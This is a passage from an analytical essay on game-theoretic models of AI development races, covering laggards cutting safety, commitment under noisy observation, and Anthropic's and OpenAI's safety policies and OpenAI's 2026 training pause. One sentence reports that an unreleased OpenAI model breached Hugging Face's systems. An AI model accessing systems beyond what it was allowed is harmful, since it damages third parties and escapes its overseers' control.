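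Suppose the target is 100 units, and the provider's training counts as only the square root of its size because it is less specific to each firm. If the provider does 2,500 units, they count as 50, and each firm adds 50. If the provider does 10,000, the firms add nothing. More training by the provider never lowers the total, and raises it once the firms have stopped contributing. The provider may still do too little, because it cannot charge for the full benefit of its work.

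Minimum standards do not backfire in Tsoy's model. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters as well. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree how to share revenue before the generalist invests, so the generalist bears none of the extra cost it leaves to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fees after investing, and customers that still have to pay for safety will pay the provider less.

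Neither model is very informative about rival developers of the most powerful systems. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and in the approximation he solves, a firm's safety investment does not depend on its competitors'. Laufer and colleagues assume that a safer product earns more revenue, an incentive that may be weak for precautions customers never notice.

### Whether a shared disaster drops out of the calculation

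Tan argues that a shared disaster cannot deter a race because a developer's expected loss from it is the same whoever deploys first. Let π be the probability that the AI is safe, V the prize, D the loss from a disaster and I the cost of deployment. In a winner-takes-all race, deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − π)D. The difference is πV − I, which does not depend on D.

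This works only if the probability of disaster is the same whether or not the player holds back. If holding back changes it from 1 − π to h, the difference becomes πV − I − (1 − π − h)D, and the disaster matters again. With the earlier values of π = 0.5 and I = 10, deploying first is better only if the prize is above these amounts:

| Probability of disaster if the player holds back | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
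| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (no change) | 20 | 20 |
| 40% | 40 | 220 |
| 0% | 120 | 1,020 |

Tan applies the top row's assumption to AI and the bottom row's to a nuclear standoff, where holding back preserves the peace. The middle row shows that the cancellation fails even if restraint lowers the risk by just ten percentage points, because a larger disaster then makes deployment much less attractive.

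Restraint by one developer could lower the risk in several ways. The rival might wait too, if it notices and trusts the pause, or it might deploy later and use the extra time for safety research. Tan's formula makes AI safer the longer developers work on safety before deployment, but he compares leading and following at the same moment, so his comparison leaves out the benefit of a delay. And if both developers would otherwise eventually deploy, each with an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, one developer's restraint would reduce the total risk from 36% to 20%.

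Private liability would also undo the cancellation, because only the developer that deploys would pay it. Tan calculates that the liability would have to be twice D for deployment to be worthwhile only when it benefits the two players overall. He accepts that nobody could post that much money in advance, but argues that smaller amounts would still help.

A similar cancellation appears in the first table of this section. Under the weakest link, A does nothing if B is at 0, and would do nothing even if a disaster were a thousand times worse, because A's caution could not prevent one. If A sees B at 0.3, the size of the disaster affects A's choice, and A matches B's level. Tan's result therefore describes a developer whose rival is certain to be reckless, and it gives no reason to expect the same conduct toward a visibly careful rival.

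## Cutting corners to overtake a visibly cautious rival

A developer that sees a rival being careful may be able to win by lowering its own safety level. In the Armstrong model, the laggard does this whenever overtaking gives it a higher payoff than losing. Armstrong and colleagues have the teams choose their safety levels at the same time, so the calculations below apply their payoffs to a case they did not study, in which the laggard sees the leader's level before choosing its own.

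### When overtaking pays

As in the earlier example, the laggard does better by overtaking if the leader's visible safety level, s₁, is above Δ/e, or equivalently if es₁ > Δ. Here es₁ is what the laggard gains by taking the leader's place at the same level of safety, and Δ is the safety it has to give up to do so.

With a capability gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.3, the laggard overtakes any leader whose visible level is above 0.33.

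| Leader's visible level | Laggard's payoff if it stays behind | Laggard's payoff if it just overtakes | Winner | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Laggard | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.60 | Laggard | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Laggard | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.20 | Leader | 70% |

The laggard cuts safety only as far as it must to overtake, because any further cut makes its own AI less likely to work. Against a fully safe leader, it lowers its safety level to just below 0.9. The leader's caution makes overtaking most tempting here, but the resulting chance of disaster is the lowest in the table.

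This is true only if the exchange ends there. If the leader can respond, the gradual descent described earlier begins, and it stops only when the leader reaches 0.33, where the chance of disaster is 67%. Most of the danger therefore comes from the later replies. (A leader that can commit to one level for good faces a different choice, which the next section takes up.)

### What would make the cut larger

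The laggard may not know exactly how far behind it is. Suppose it knows only that the gap is between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, and that the leader is fully safe. Cutting its safety level to 0.9 now wins only half the time. The laggard's best choice is 0.85, which wins 75% of the time. The chance of disaster rises only from 10% to about 11%, because the leader still wins safely in the remaining cases. But with enmity of 0.9, the laggard would cut to 0.8 to be sure of winning, and the chance of disaster would be 20%. A noisy reading of the leader's safety level has a similar effect, since the laggard has to beat a score that combines capability and safety.

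Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads have a large effect on who wins. In this example, the laggard instead cuts safety more when the winner is uncertain. The results differ because both states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their safety levels, so both have a reason to cut safety when a small lead can decide the race, whereas the leader in this example stays at full safety whatever the laggard does.

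A mistaken belief about the gap can be more harmful than uncertainty about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that overestimating a rival's capability may lead a developer to overinvest in capability and raise the risk. If the laggard in the example thought the gap was 0.2 when it was actually 0.1, it would cut its safety level to just under 0.8 and double the chance of disaster.

The laggard also cuts safety further if winning by a wide margin is worth more than winning narrowly. Suppose each 0.1 by which the laggard's score exceeds the leader's adds 20% to the value of success. The laggard then does best at a safety level of 0.7, with a 30% chance of disaster. If each 0.1 added only 10%, its best safety level would still be just below 0.9.

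Adding more laggards makes a much bigger difference. If a third developer is 0.1 behind the laggard, with the same enmity, and the leader stays at full safety, both laggards can easily overtake the leader, so their main competition is each other. If they choose their safety levels at the same time, the better-placed one can choose no higher than 0.33 in equilibrium without giving the other a reason to overtake. The chance of disaster is then at least 67%, compared with 10% when there is a single laggard.

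Adding teams also increases the danger in the original model when everyone knows everyone's capabilities. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability when there are more teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarizes a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed.

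### Which laggards gamble

In the Armstrong model, the laggard cannot wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds that option in a model of two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. In every period, each state decides which version of the technology to deploy, if any, and then has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

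A state can deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows or, at level 2 or above, a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster. If an attempt fails harmlessly, the race continues. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. These are the Armstrong payoffs reduced by 1.

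Stafford and colleagues compare a race in which one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1 with a race in which both are at level 2. If both are at level 2 and both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of −e/2, where e is enmity. An attempt with the weaker version has probability a of ending the race, whether in victory or disaster, and probability d of causing a disaster. The attempt is worthwhile if ea is above 2d. If a is 0.13 and d is 0.01, a state will stop waiting once enmity exceeds about 0.15.

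The laggard's only version is its most powerful one, so its attempts are more dangerous. Suppose, for simplicity, that the leader is certain to win if the laggard waits. The laggard's expected payoff from waiting is then −e, where e is the level of enmity. An attempt is better if ea > d, where a is the chance that the attempt ends the race and d is the risk of disaster. If d is 10%, the laggard makes an attempt at any enmity above 0.25 when a is 40%, but only above 0.67 when a is 15%.

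In the full model, the laggard might also catch up by waiting, but its decision still depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that a basic version ends the race.

| Enmity × chance that a basic version ends the race | Laggard at level 1 | Both states at level 2 | More dangerous situation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | Waits | Both wait for mastery | Neither has any risk |
| Intermediate | Waits unless it catches up | Both deploy the weaker version | Tie |
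| High | Deploys immediately | Both deploy the weaker version | One state behind |

Stafford and colleagues prove that a tie is at least as safe as a gap when the weaker version has a low risk, the most powerful version has an intermediate risk, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. Their calculations suggest that the same holds for many other parameter values when enmity and the weaker version's performance are both high.

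A laggard that cuts corners can make the leader less careful too. Since a disaster would harm both states, the leader may deploy a riskier version to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If a disaster would harm only the state that caused it, the leader loses this motive, but the main results still hold.

The states see each other's knowledge, but they choose their versions at the same time in each period. The model therefore shows which laggards are most likely to gamble, but not how they would respond to a leader's visible caution. It also has several equilibria. Stafford and colleagues study the safest one, so real states that failed to coordinate might take more risk.

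### Why safer technology can increase the danger

Making a technology safer can lead a state to deploy it too early, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state starts ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster. If the most powerful version has a 22% risk, both states wait and deploy the weaker version only if the laggard catches up. The overall chance of disaster is about 4%.

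Suppose safety research reduces the risk of disaster from the most powerful version from 22% to 15%. Both states now deploy that version immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 16%. Even if research reduced the version's risk to 5%, the overall chance would be about 5%, still higher than before the research.

Once the risk of the powerful version falls below about 20%, states become willing to use it when they are tied. Below about 17%, the laggard uses it without waiting to catch up. When enmity is higher, states deploy dangerous versions anyway, so improving safety is more likely to reduce the overall risk.

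Unlike free-riding, which is a response to a rival's precautions, risk compensation is a response to the lower risk of a state's own technology. A careful leader could still cause it by publishing a safety technique that the laggard can copy. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a partial safety improvement until it is large enough to reduce the risk substantially, or work on making less powerful versions of the technology safer. They make both suggestions about weapons technologies and do not claim that sharing safety research is generally harmful.

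### Deterrence, release dates and pauses

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) combines the Armstrong race with a model of economic growth. More AI use makes everyone richer but lowers the chance of survival. The leader uses the socially best amount of AI if that is enough to deter the laggard. Otherwise, it increases its use only until the laggard is indifferent between racing and losing. It needs less extra AI when its lead is wide and more when enmity is high.

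Deterrence works in this model because richer people care less about further consumption than about survival, so the prize for overtaking becomes less attractive while the added risk stays the same. The Armstrong model has the same structure. As the leader's safety level falls, the laggard's gain from winning (es₁) shrinks, but the safety it must give up (Δ) does not.

Currie's numbers are less reliable than the mechanism. In one example, competition lowers the chance of survival from 67% to 25%. But the draft's formula leaves out the extra growth the laggard would gain by using more AI to overtake. Including that growth lowers the chance to about 9% and raises the lead needed for a socially optimal outcome from 3.6 to about 29 units of AI use. Even with this correction, a wider lead reduces the danger and enmity increases it.

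*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models caution as waiting to release. Two firms' systems become better and safer over time, but the first to release gets 70% of the market. A firm without a rival would release at time 2.40, when its system has reached 91% of its maximum quality. Competition brings the first release forward to time 0.38, when quality is about 32% of the maximum.

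Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, but this does not follow from the payoffs. Each would get about 0.15, while a firm that let the other release first and waited until 2.40 would get about 0.21. Only one firm should therefore rush. If that firm knew its rival would wait until 2.40 whatever happened, it could wait until just before then to release. As in the Armstrong descent, the large loss of safety comes from each firm's fear that the other will release slightly earlier.

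Qi's claim that a faster firm rushes more when its rival is slow also seems inconsistent with the payoffs. A rival that improves half as fast would not want to be first until about 0.62, so the faster firm could safely wait until then. The slower firm would follow at the date it would have chosen without competition.

A laggard can also take advantage of a pause without adding to the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh describe a pacing equilibrium in which the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold and then pauses, while the laggard always races to catch up. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's capability, so the laggard adds no risk while it is behind. If it catches up, both firms pause, provided they are not too far beyond the threshold. The laggard would probably add to the risk if it could catch up by skipping precautions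 that protect everyone.

### Competitors who know they are behind

Sports competitions offer some evidence on whether people who are slightly behind take more risks. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympics and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete has six attempts and announces the weight before each one. A heavier weight improves the athlete's score if the lift succeeds, but each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by roughly 1.2 percentage points. The announced weight therefore measures how much risk the athlete intends to take, separately from how well the lift goes.

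Genakos and Pagliero compared the weights that the same athlete announced at different ranks within one competition. Athletes announced about 0.9 kg more in sixth place than in first. Estimates that account for the effect of earlier attempts on rank put the difference at 1.8 kg or more, about half the usual increase between attempts. The effect shrank below sixth place, and athletes below 17th place took no significantly greater risk than leaders.

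Athletes seemed to respond to what they could gain. Neighboring ranks differed most between first and second place and between third and fourth, where a medal was at stake. Compared with athletes who had close rivals on both sides, those with a close rival ahead and a distant one behind announced 1.2 kg more, and those with a distant rival ahead and a close one behind announced 1.2 kg less.

The athletes always knew their rank, so the data cannot show how they would have behaved without knowing it. A failed lift also harms only the athlete who attempts it, whereas a developer that cuts corners may endanger its rivals and everyone else.

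*Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports experiments on how rankings affected the investment decisions of 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Rankings led underperforming professionals to take more risk, even when the task was not described as investing. Students responded only to tournament incentives, so being behind in a ranking may matter mostly to people whose work has taught them to care about rank.

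*Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* studied professional teams in a natural experiment where one side started with an advantage, and did not find the extra risk-taking that theory predicts from the side that is behind. But in the laboratory AI race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind did choose Unsafe more often, as a later section describes.

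These studies show that being behind can encourage risk. Exploitation also requires competitors to cut corners because a rival is careful, and none of the studies shows this. A weightlifter in sixth place, for example, may take the same gamble whether the leader is cautious or reckless.

### Laggards that give up

A laggard can also be too far behind for overtaking to be worthwhile. In the Armstrong model with an observed leader, this happens when the gap exceeds es₁, the product of enmity and the leader's safety level. With enmity of 0.3 and a fully safe leader (s₁ = 1), the threshold is a gap of 0.3.

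| Capability gap | Laggard's response | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | Cuts to just under 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.20 | Cuts to just under 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.29 | Cuts to just under 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.35 | Stays behind | 0% |

The danger grows as the gap widens, because a laggard that is further behind has to cut more corners to overtake. The danger disappears when the laggard gives up. The weightlifters also took more risks and then fewer as they moved down the ranking. Stafford and colleagues compare the most dangerous laggards to runners who are behind but could still win by taking a shortcut. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a developer may concede after learning that it is far behind, which lowers the risk.

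But a laggard's decision to give up may not last. Stafford and colleagues warn that openness between rivals, including the loss of secrets to cyberattacks, could put a laggard that had no realistic chance in a position to gamble. It could also make a leader hurry to use its advantage before losing it.

The same pattern complicates attempts to make a race safer by changing the gap. In the example, increasing the gap from 0.20 to 0.29 makes a disaster more likely, while increasing it to 0.35 removes the risk. Helping the laggard catch up also reduces the danger, as long as the leader stays at full safety. Stafford and colleagues consider both widening and narrowing the gap as options for outside countries, but suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity never reduces the risk of disaster. In the example with a gap of 0.20, reducing enmity from 0.3 to below 0.2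 would make the laggard accept defeat by a fully safe leader.

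## Public safety commitments by the developer that moves first

A leader that stays at full safety lets the laggard overtake it, but might still prefer being overtaken to cutting its own precautions. Suppose the leader chooses its safety level first, in public, and cannot change it afterward. The results below again use the payoffs from Armstrong and colleagues, who did not study this order of moves.

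### When the leader commits first

The leader has two sensible options. It can deter the laggard by committing to a safety level of Δ/e, the highest level at which the laggard gains nothing by overtaking, and win with a payoff of Δ/e. Or it can concede the race by committing to full safety. The laggard then wins with a safety level just under 1 − Δ, and the leader gets (1 − e)(1 − Δ). Any level in between is worse for the leader than conceding, because the laggard still overtakes and has to cut its own safety further to do so.

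With a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.3, the leader's payoff is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 if it concedes and 0.33 if it deters the laggard. It therefore concedes, and the chance of disaster is 10% rather than 67%. If enmity is 0.9 instead, the payoff is 0.09 from conceding and 0.11 from deterrence, so the leader deters the laggard and the chance of disaster stays at 89%.

At this gap, the leader concedes if enmity is between about 0.13 and 0.87. Below that range, the leader can deter the laggard with a small cut in safety, and above it, the leader minds losing too much to concede. A binding first move by the leader never makes the race more dangerous than the safest equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The leader concedes only if (1 − e)(1 − Δ) is above Δ/e, and the winner's safety level, about 1 − Δ, is then also above Δ/e.

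However, a wider lead can increase the danger. With enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.15 ahead concedes, and the chance of disaster is 15%. A leader that is 0.25 ahead deters the laggard with a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Once the gap is above 0.2, the leader never concedes, whatever its enmity.

### When the laggard commits first

If the laggard commits first, the leader can set its safety level up to Δ above the laggard's and still win. The laggard will lose whatever it does, so it wants the winner to be as safe as possible. It therefore commits to a safety level of at least 1 − Δ. The leader then chooses full safety and still wins, so the chance of disaster is zero.

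| Order of moves (gap of 0.1) | Enmity 0.3: leader, laggard | Chance of disaster | Enmity 0.9: leader, laggard | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simultaneous (safest equilibrium) | 0.33, 0.23 | 67% | 0.11, 0.01 | 89% |
| Leader commits first | 0.63, 0.90 | 10% | 0.11, 0.01 | 89% |
| Laggard commits first | 1.00, 0.70 | 0% | 1.00, 0.10 | 0% |

When enmity is 0.9, both developers are better off if the laggard commits first. When it is 0.3, each would rather the other committed first, so both might wait. They might find it easier to agree before they know who will be ahead. In the model of the windfall pledge, Bova and colleagues calculate a developer's expected payoff at that stage, when every developer has the same chance of winning. With two developers, it is the expected safety level multiplied by 1 − e/2, where e is enmity. When enmity is 0.3, the payoff is 0.85 if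 the laggard will commit first, about 0.77 if the leader will, and 0.28 if neither will. Both developers would therefore favor a rule that whichever falls behind must commit first.

### What the results depend on

These results assume two developers with the same enmity, a capability gap that both know, and a disaster that only the winner can cause. Adding a third developer can reverse the leader's choice. In the earlier example with two laggards 0.1 apart, competition between them pushed the winner's safety level down to 0.33 or less. A leader with enmity of 0.3 would then get a payoff of at most 0.23 by conceding, so it would return to deterrence, with a 67% chance of disaster.

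*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) summarizes two further conditions that the game theorist Thomas Schelling set for a commitment to give its maker an advantage. The commitment must be irreversible, and the rival must learn of it reliably.

Irreversibility matters because the developer that commits first could gain a lot by going back on its commitment. If the leader has committed to full safety and the laggard has replied with just under 0.9, the leader could win by lowering its safety level very slightly, which would raise its payoff from 0.63 to almost 1. If the laggard had instead committed to 0.9 and the leader had replied with full safety, the laggard could also lower its level very slightly and get almost 0.9 rather than 0.7.

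### Commitments that rivals see imperfectly

The second condition turns out to be surprisingly strict. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's own example. With its two actions relabeled Safe and Unsafe, and the first mover's payoff given first, the game is:

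| | Follower Safe | Follower Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First mover Safe | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| First mover Unsafe | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

This works like the earlier example of the internet provider and its customer. If the follower cannot see the first move, both developers choose Unsafe and each gets a payoff of 4. If the follower sees the move perfectly, both choose Safe and the first mover gets 5.

If the follower sees a report that is right only 99% of the time, there is no equilibrium in which the first mover is certain to choose Safe. If the first mover were certain to choose Safe, the follower would know this, treat any report of Unsafe as a mistake, and choose Safe whatever the report said. The first mover could then choose Unsafe and get 6 instead of 5. In the only equilibrium in pure strategies, where nobody randomizes, both developers choose Unsafe and the follower ignores the report.

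By the same reasoning, noise undermines the commitments that would reduce risk in the race model. If the laggard were certain that the leader had chosen full safety, it would ignore a noisy reading that suggested otherwise, and the leader could then lower its safety level and win. Deterrence, the dangerous commitment, is more robust to noise because the leader's choice of Δ/e is already part of an equilibrium when the developers move simultaneously.

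### The reply to Bagwell

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. Bagwell's game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium whose outcome is close to that of full commitment when the noise is small.

When the report is 99% accurate, the first mover in this equilibrium is Safe 99% of the time. The follower is always Safe after a report of Safe. A report of Unsafe is equally likely to reflect a rare Unsafe move or an error about a common Safe one, so the follower has no reason to prefer either action. It then chooses Unsafe 51% of the time, just enough to keep the first mover from being Unsafe more often. The first mover gets 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy's calculations show that this kind of equilibrium exists as long as the report is at least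 75% accurate.

In a third equilibrium, the first mover is Safe only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of how players choose between equilibria to argue that the players would settle on the one close to full commitment. Their general result needs some regularity conditions, which the race model may not satisfy because a tiny change in safety can decide who wins.

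*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the analysis to games with several first movers and followers. In nearly all such games, at least one outcome that is possible with perfect observation remains approximately possible when observation is slightly noisy.

*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that, even without noise, a commitment loses its value in many standard games if observing it has any cost for the follower, however small. A follower that is sure what the first mover did will not bear the cost of checking, and a first mover that expects nobody to check has no reason to keep its commitment. The commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational.

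### What people did with noisy reports

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on students, using a game with the same structure as his example. In each round, first movers wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew a numbered chip from an urn. The number determined whether the report on the outside of the envelope would be true. Followers read the report and chose their own action before opening the envelope. Nobody met the same partner twice, so first movers could not build a reputation with a particular follower. The table shows how many first movers chose the action that is best for them when followers observe it perfectly (Safe in the example above).

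| Accuracy of the report | First round | Last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% (five rounds) | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90% (ten rounds) | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Followers who saw a report of the commitment action matched it in 196 of 212 cases, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium followers ignore the report. They mostly took the report as true, and first movers learned that they would. Huck and Müller suspect that some participants in the group with perfect reports became bored and switched for variety. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

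When reports were 90% accurate, most first movers initially chose as Bagwell predicted and changed only after seeing how followers responded. AI developers that publish a policy every year or two may get some of this experience, but a race for the most powerful systems might happen only once. The errors in the reports were also random, and followers might have trusted the reports less if the first movers had written them.

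### Conditional and unconditional commitments

A developer can make an unconditional commitment to a safety level, which holds whatever its rivals do, or a conditional commitment to a rule, such as being Safe only if the rival is Safe. The two-player examples show how much the difference can matter. In each, the first developer makes a binding commitment and the rival chooses its best response.

| Case | "We will be Safe": rival's choice and first developer's payoff | "We will be Safe only if you are": rival's choice and first developer's payoff |
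| --- | --- | --- |
| Reciprocity | Safe, 45 | Safe, 45 |
| Free-riding | Unsafe, 44 | Safe, 45 |
| Exploitation | Unsafe, 3 | Safe, 45 |

In the exploitation case, the conditional promise leaves the rival with a choice between mutual safety, where its payoff is 45, and mutual carelessness, where its payoff is 32. It can no longer get 72 by being Unsafe against a Safe developer. A binding conditional promise therefore solves even a Prisoner's Dilemma that the developers play only once.

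A developer that makes a conditional promise must observe its rival's conduct fairly accurately before responding, whereas an unconditional promise requires no information about the rival. If the developer sometimes mistakes Safe for Unsafe, the rival's caution can go unrewarded, and the opposite mistake lets a careless rival avoid the consequences. In the exploitation case, the rival does better by being Safe only if the first developer reads its conduct correctly at least 84% of the time.

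Conditional promises can also leave everybody waiting. If two developers each promise to pause once the other does, both can keep their word without ever pausing. The pledges in the repeated-race models avoided this because they took effect as soon as both sides had signed.

### Commitment devices in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues

The strongest recent support for moving first comes from the model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), in an account of the paper with comments from two of its authors, explains that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to slower and safer development, because its competitors then slow down too and all the firms can end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make a narrower claim in their abstract, that commitment devices are among several policies that can improve welfare "in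 some environments."

In the Armstrong model, too, a rival can become more careful after a credible commitment, but the committed leader loses the race. With a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.3, the laggard's safety level rises from about 0.23 in the safest simultaneous equilibrium to just under 0.9 when the leader commits to full safety, because the laggard no longer has to take such large risks to win.

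Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggest two ways to get the effect without relying on one company's promise. Industry-wide rules relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up, which may be why some firms call for regulation while investing heavily in the race. A government-sponsored project that put safety before speed could also make private competitors more cautious. As the first mover, it would have less reason than a company to abandon its commitment, though presumably only as long as the government was willing to come second.

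### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was close to an unconditional commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

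Anthropic hoped rivals would follow. In its February 2026 announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is some evidence of reciprocity, but it concerns only written policy, and the other companies might have written frameworks anyway.

Version 3.0 withdrew the unilateral commitment. Anthropic gave several reasons in the announcement. Its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

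Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

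In the Armstrong model, Anthropic's argument is sound if a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster, or if several rivals are close behind. It is much weaker with one close rival and moderate enmity, because that rival would cut safety only slightly to overtake. Anthropic has several competitors, which supports its view. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which also includes many firms, a credible commitment can still slow the others down.

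Three commitments that depend on competitors took the place of the old one.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
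| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first commitment applies when caution requires little sacrifice, since a leader that is far enough ahead can be fully safe and still win. The second is a promise to reciprocate competitors' caution, but a single careless competitor is enough to suspend it. None of the three requires a delay when the lead is narrow and some rivals are careless, which is the most dangerous situation in the Armstrong model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases as well, and it revised the policy in April to make this clearer. It also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

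In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless, and others asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. This distrust is a serious problem in any model where rivals respond to promises, because it makes the next promise less credible. In Anthropic's defense, it announced the change before its models had reached the higher thresholds, and it replaced a promise it no longer expected to keep with narrower ones. Keeping the old wording and quietly ignoring it would have misled rivals more.

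Semafor also reports that Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Each company may learn from such remarks that the other would welcome a joint slowdown, but the remarks don't commit either company to one or give either a reason to slow down first.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals and its 2026 pause

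OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

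The clause therefore lets OpenAI loosen its requirements when a rival is careless, but does not require it to be more careful when a rival is careful. OpenAI must still be more protective than the rival, which limits how far its safety can fall. In the Armstrong model, a leader with a gap of 0.1 could meet this condition and still win, by moving to a safety level of 0.6 when the laggard is at 0.5. A laggard that followed the same rule could never overtake the leader, because it can win only by being less careful, so the clause is easiest to keep for the company that is ahead.

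One critic of OpenAI's 2025 update to its framework, quoted by Fortune (2025), wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments," but was glad overall that OpenAI had made the update, which it did not strictly have to do.

Another commitment in the framework does not mention rivals. If a model reaches the highest risk level, Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This commitment was first tested in August 2026, when OpenAI found that an unreleased model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

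OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating.

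OpenAI's pause is evidence that a company will sometimes accept delays without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI said the pause greatly set back its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the new controls, while many other tasks remained paused. Because OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate, a rival would struggle to tell whether it had fully kept its commitment.

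Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework at the time, as its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Anthropic had likewise changed its policy before reaching its higher levels. Both companies could reasonably say they had learned more about the risks since writing the original rules, and OpenAI was adding safeguards. But a rule does not meet Schelling's first condition if the company that wrote it can change it just before it starts to apply. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a safety officer propose changes and the board approves them. At OpenAI, company leaders have the final say unless the board steps in.

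By December, OpenAI was asking for a shared rule that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass a series of agreed capability thresholds, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal would turn separate promises into a joint conditional commitment. It does not yet specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

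## How fast a pause is noticed, and how far the rival is trusted

A developer that pauses alone falls behind until its rival notices and pauses too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how long that wait can be before neither firm is willing to pause first, and what changes if a firm doubts that its rival would ever pause. In their model, a firm's only safety choice is to stop development for good.

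### The race and its risk

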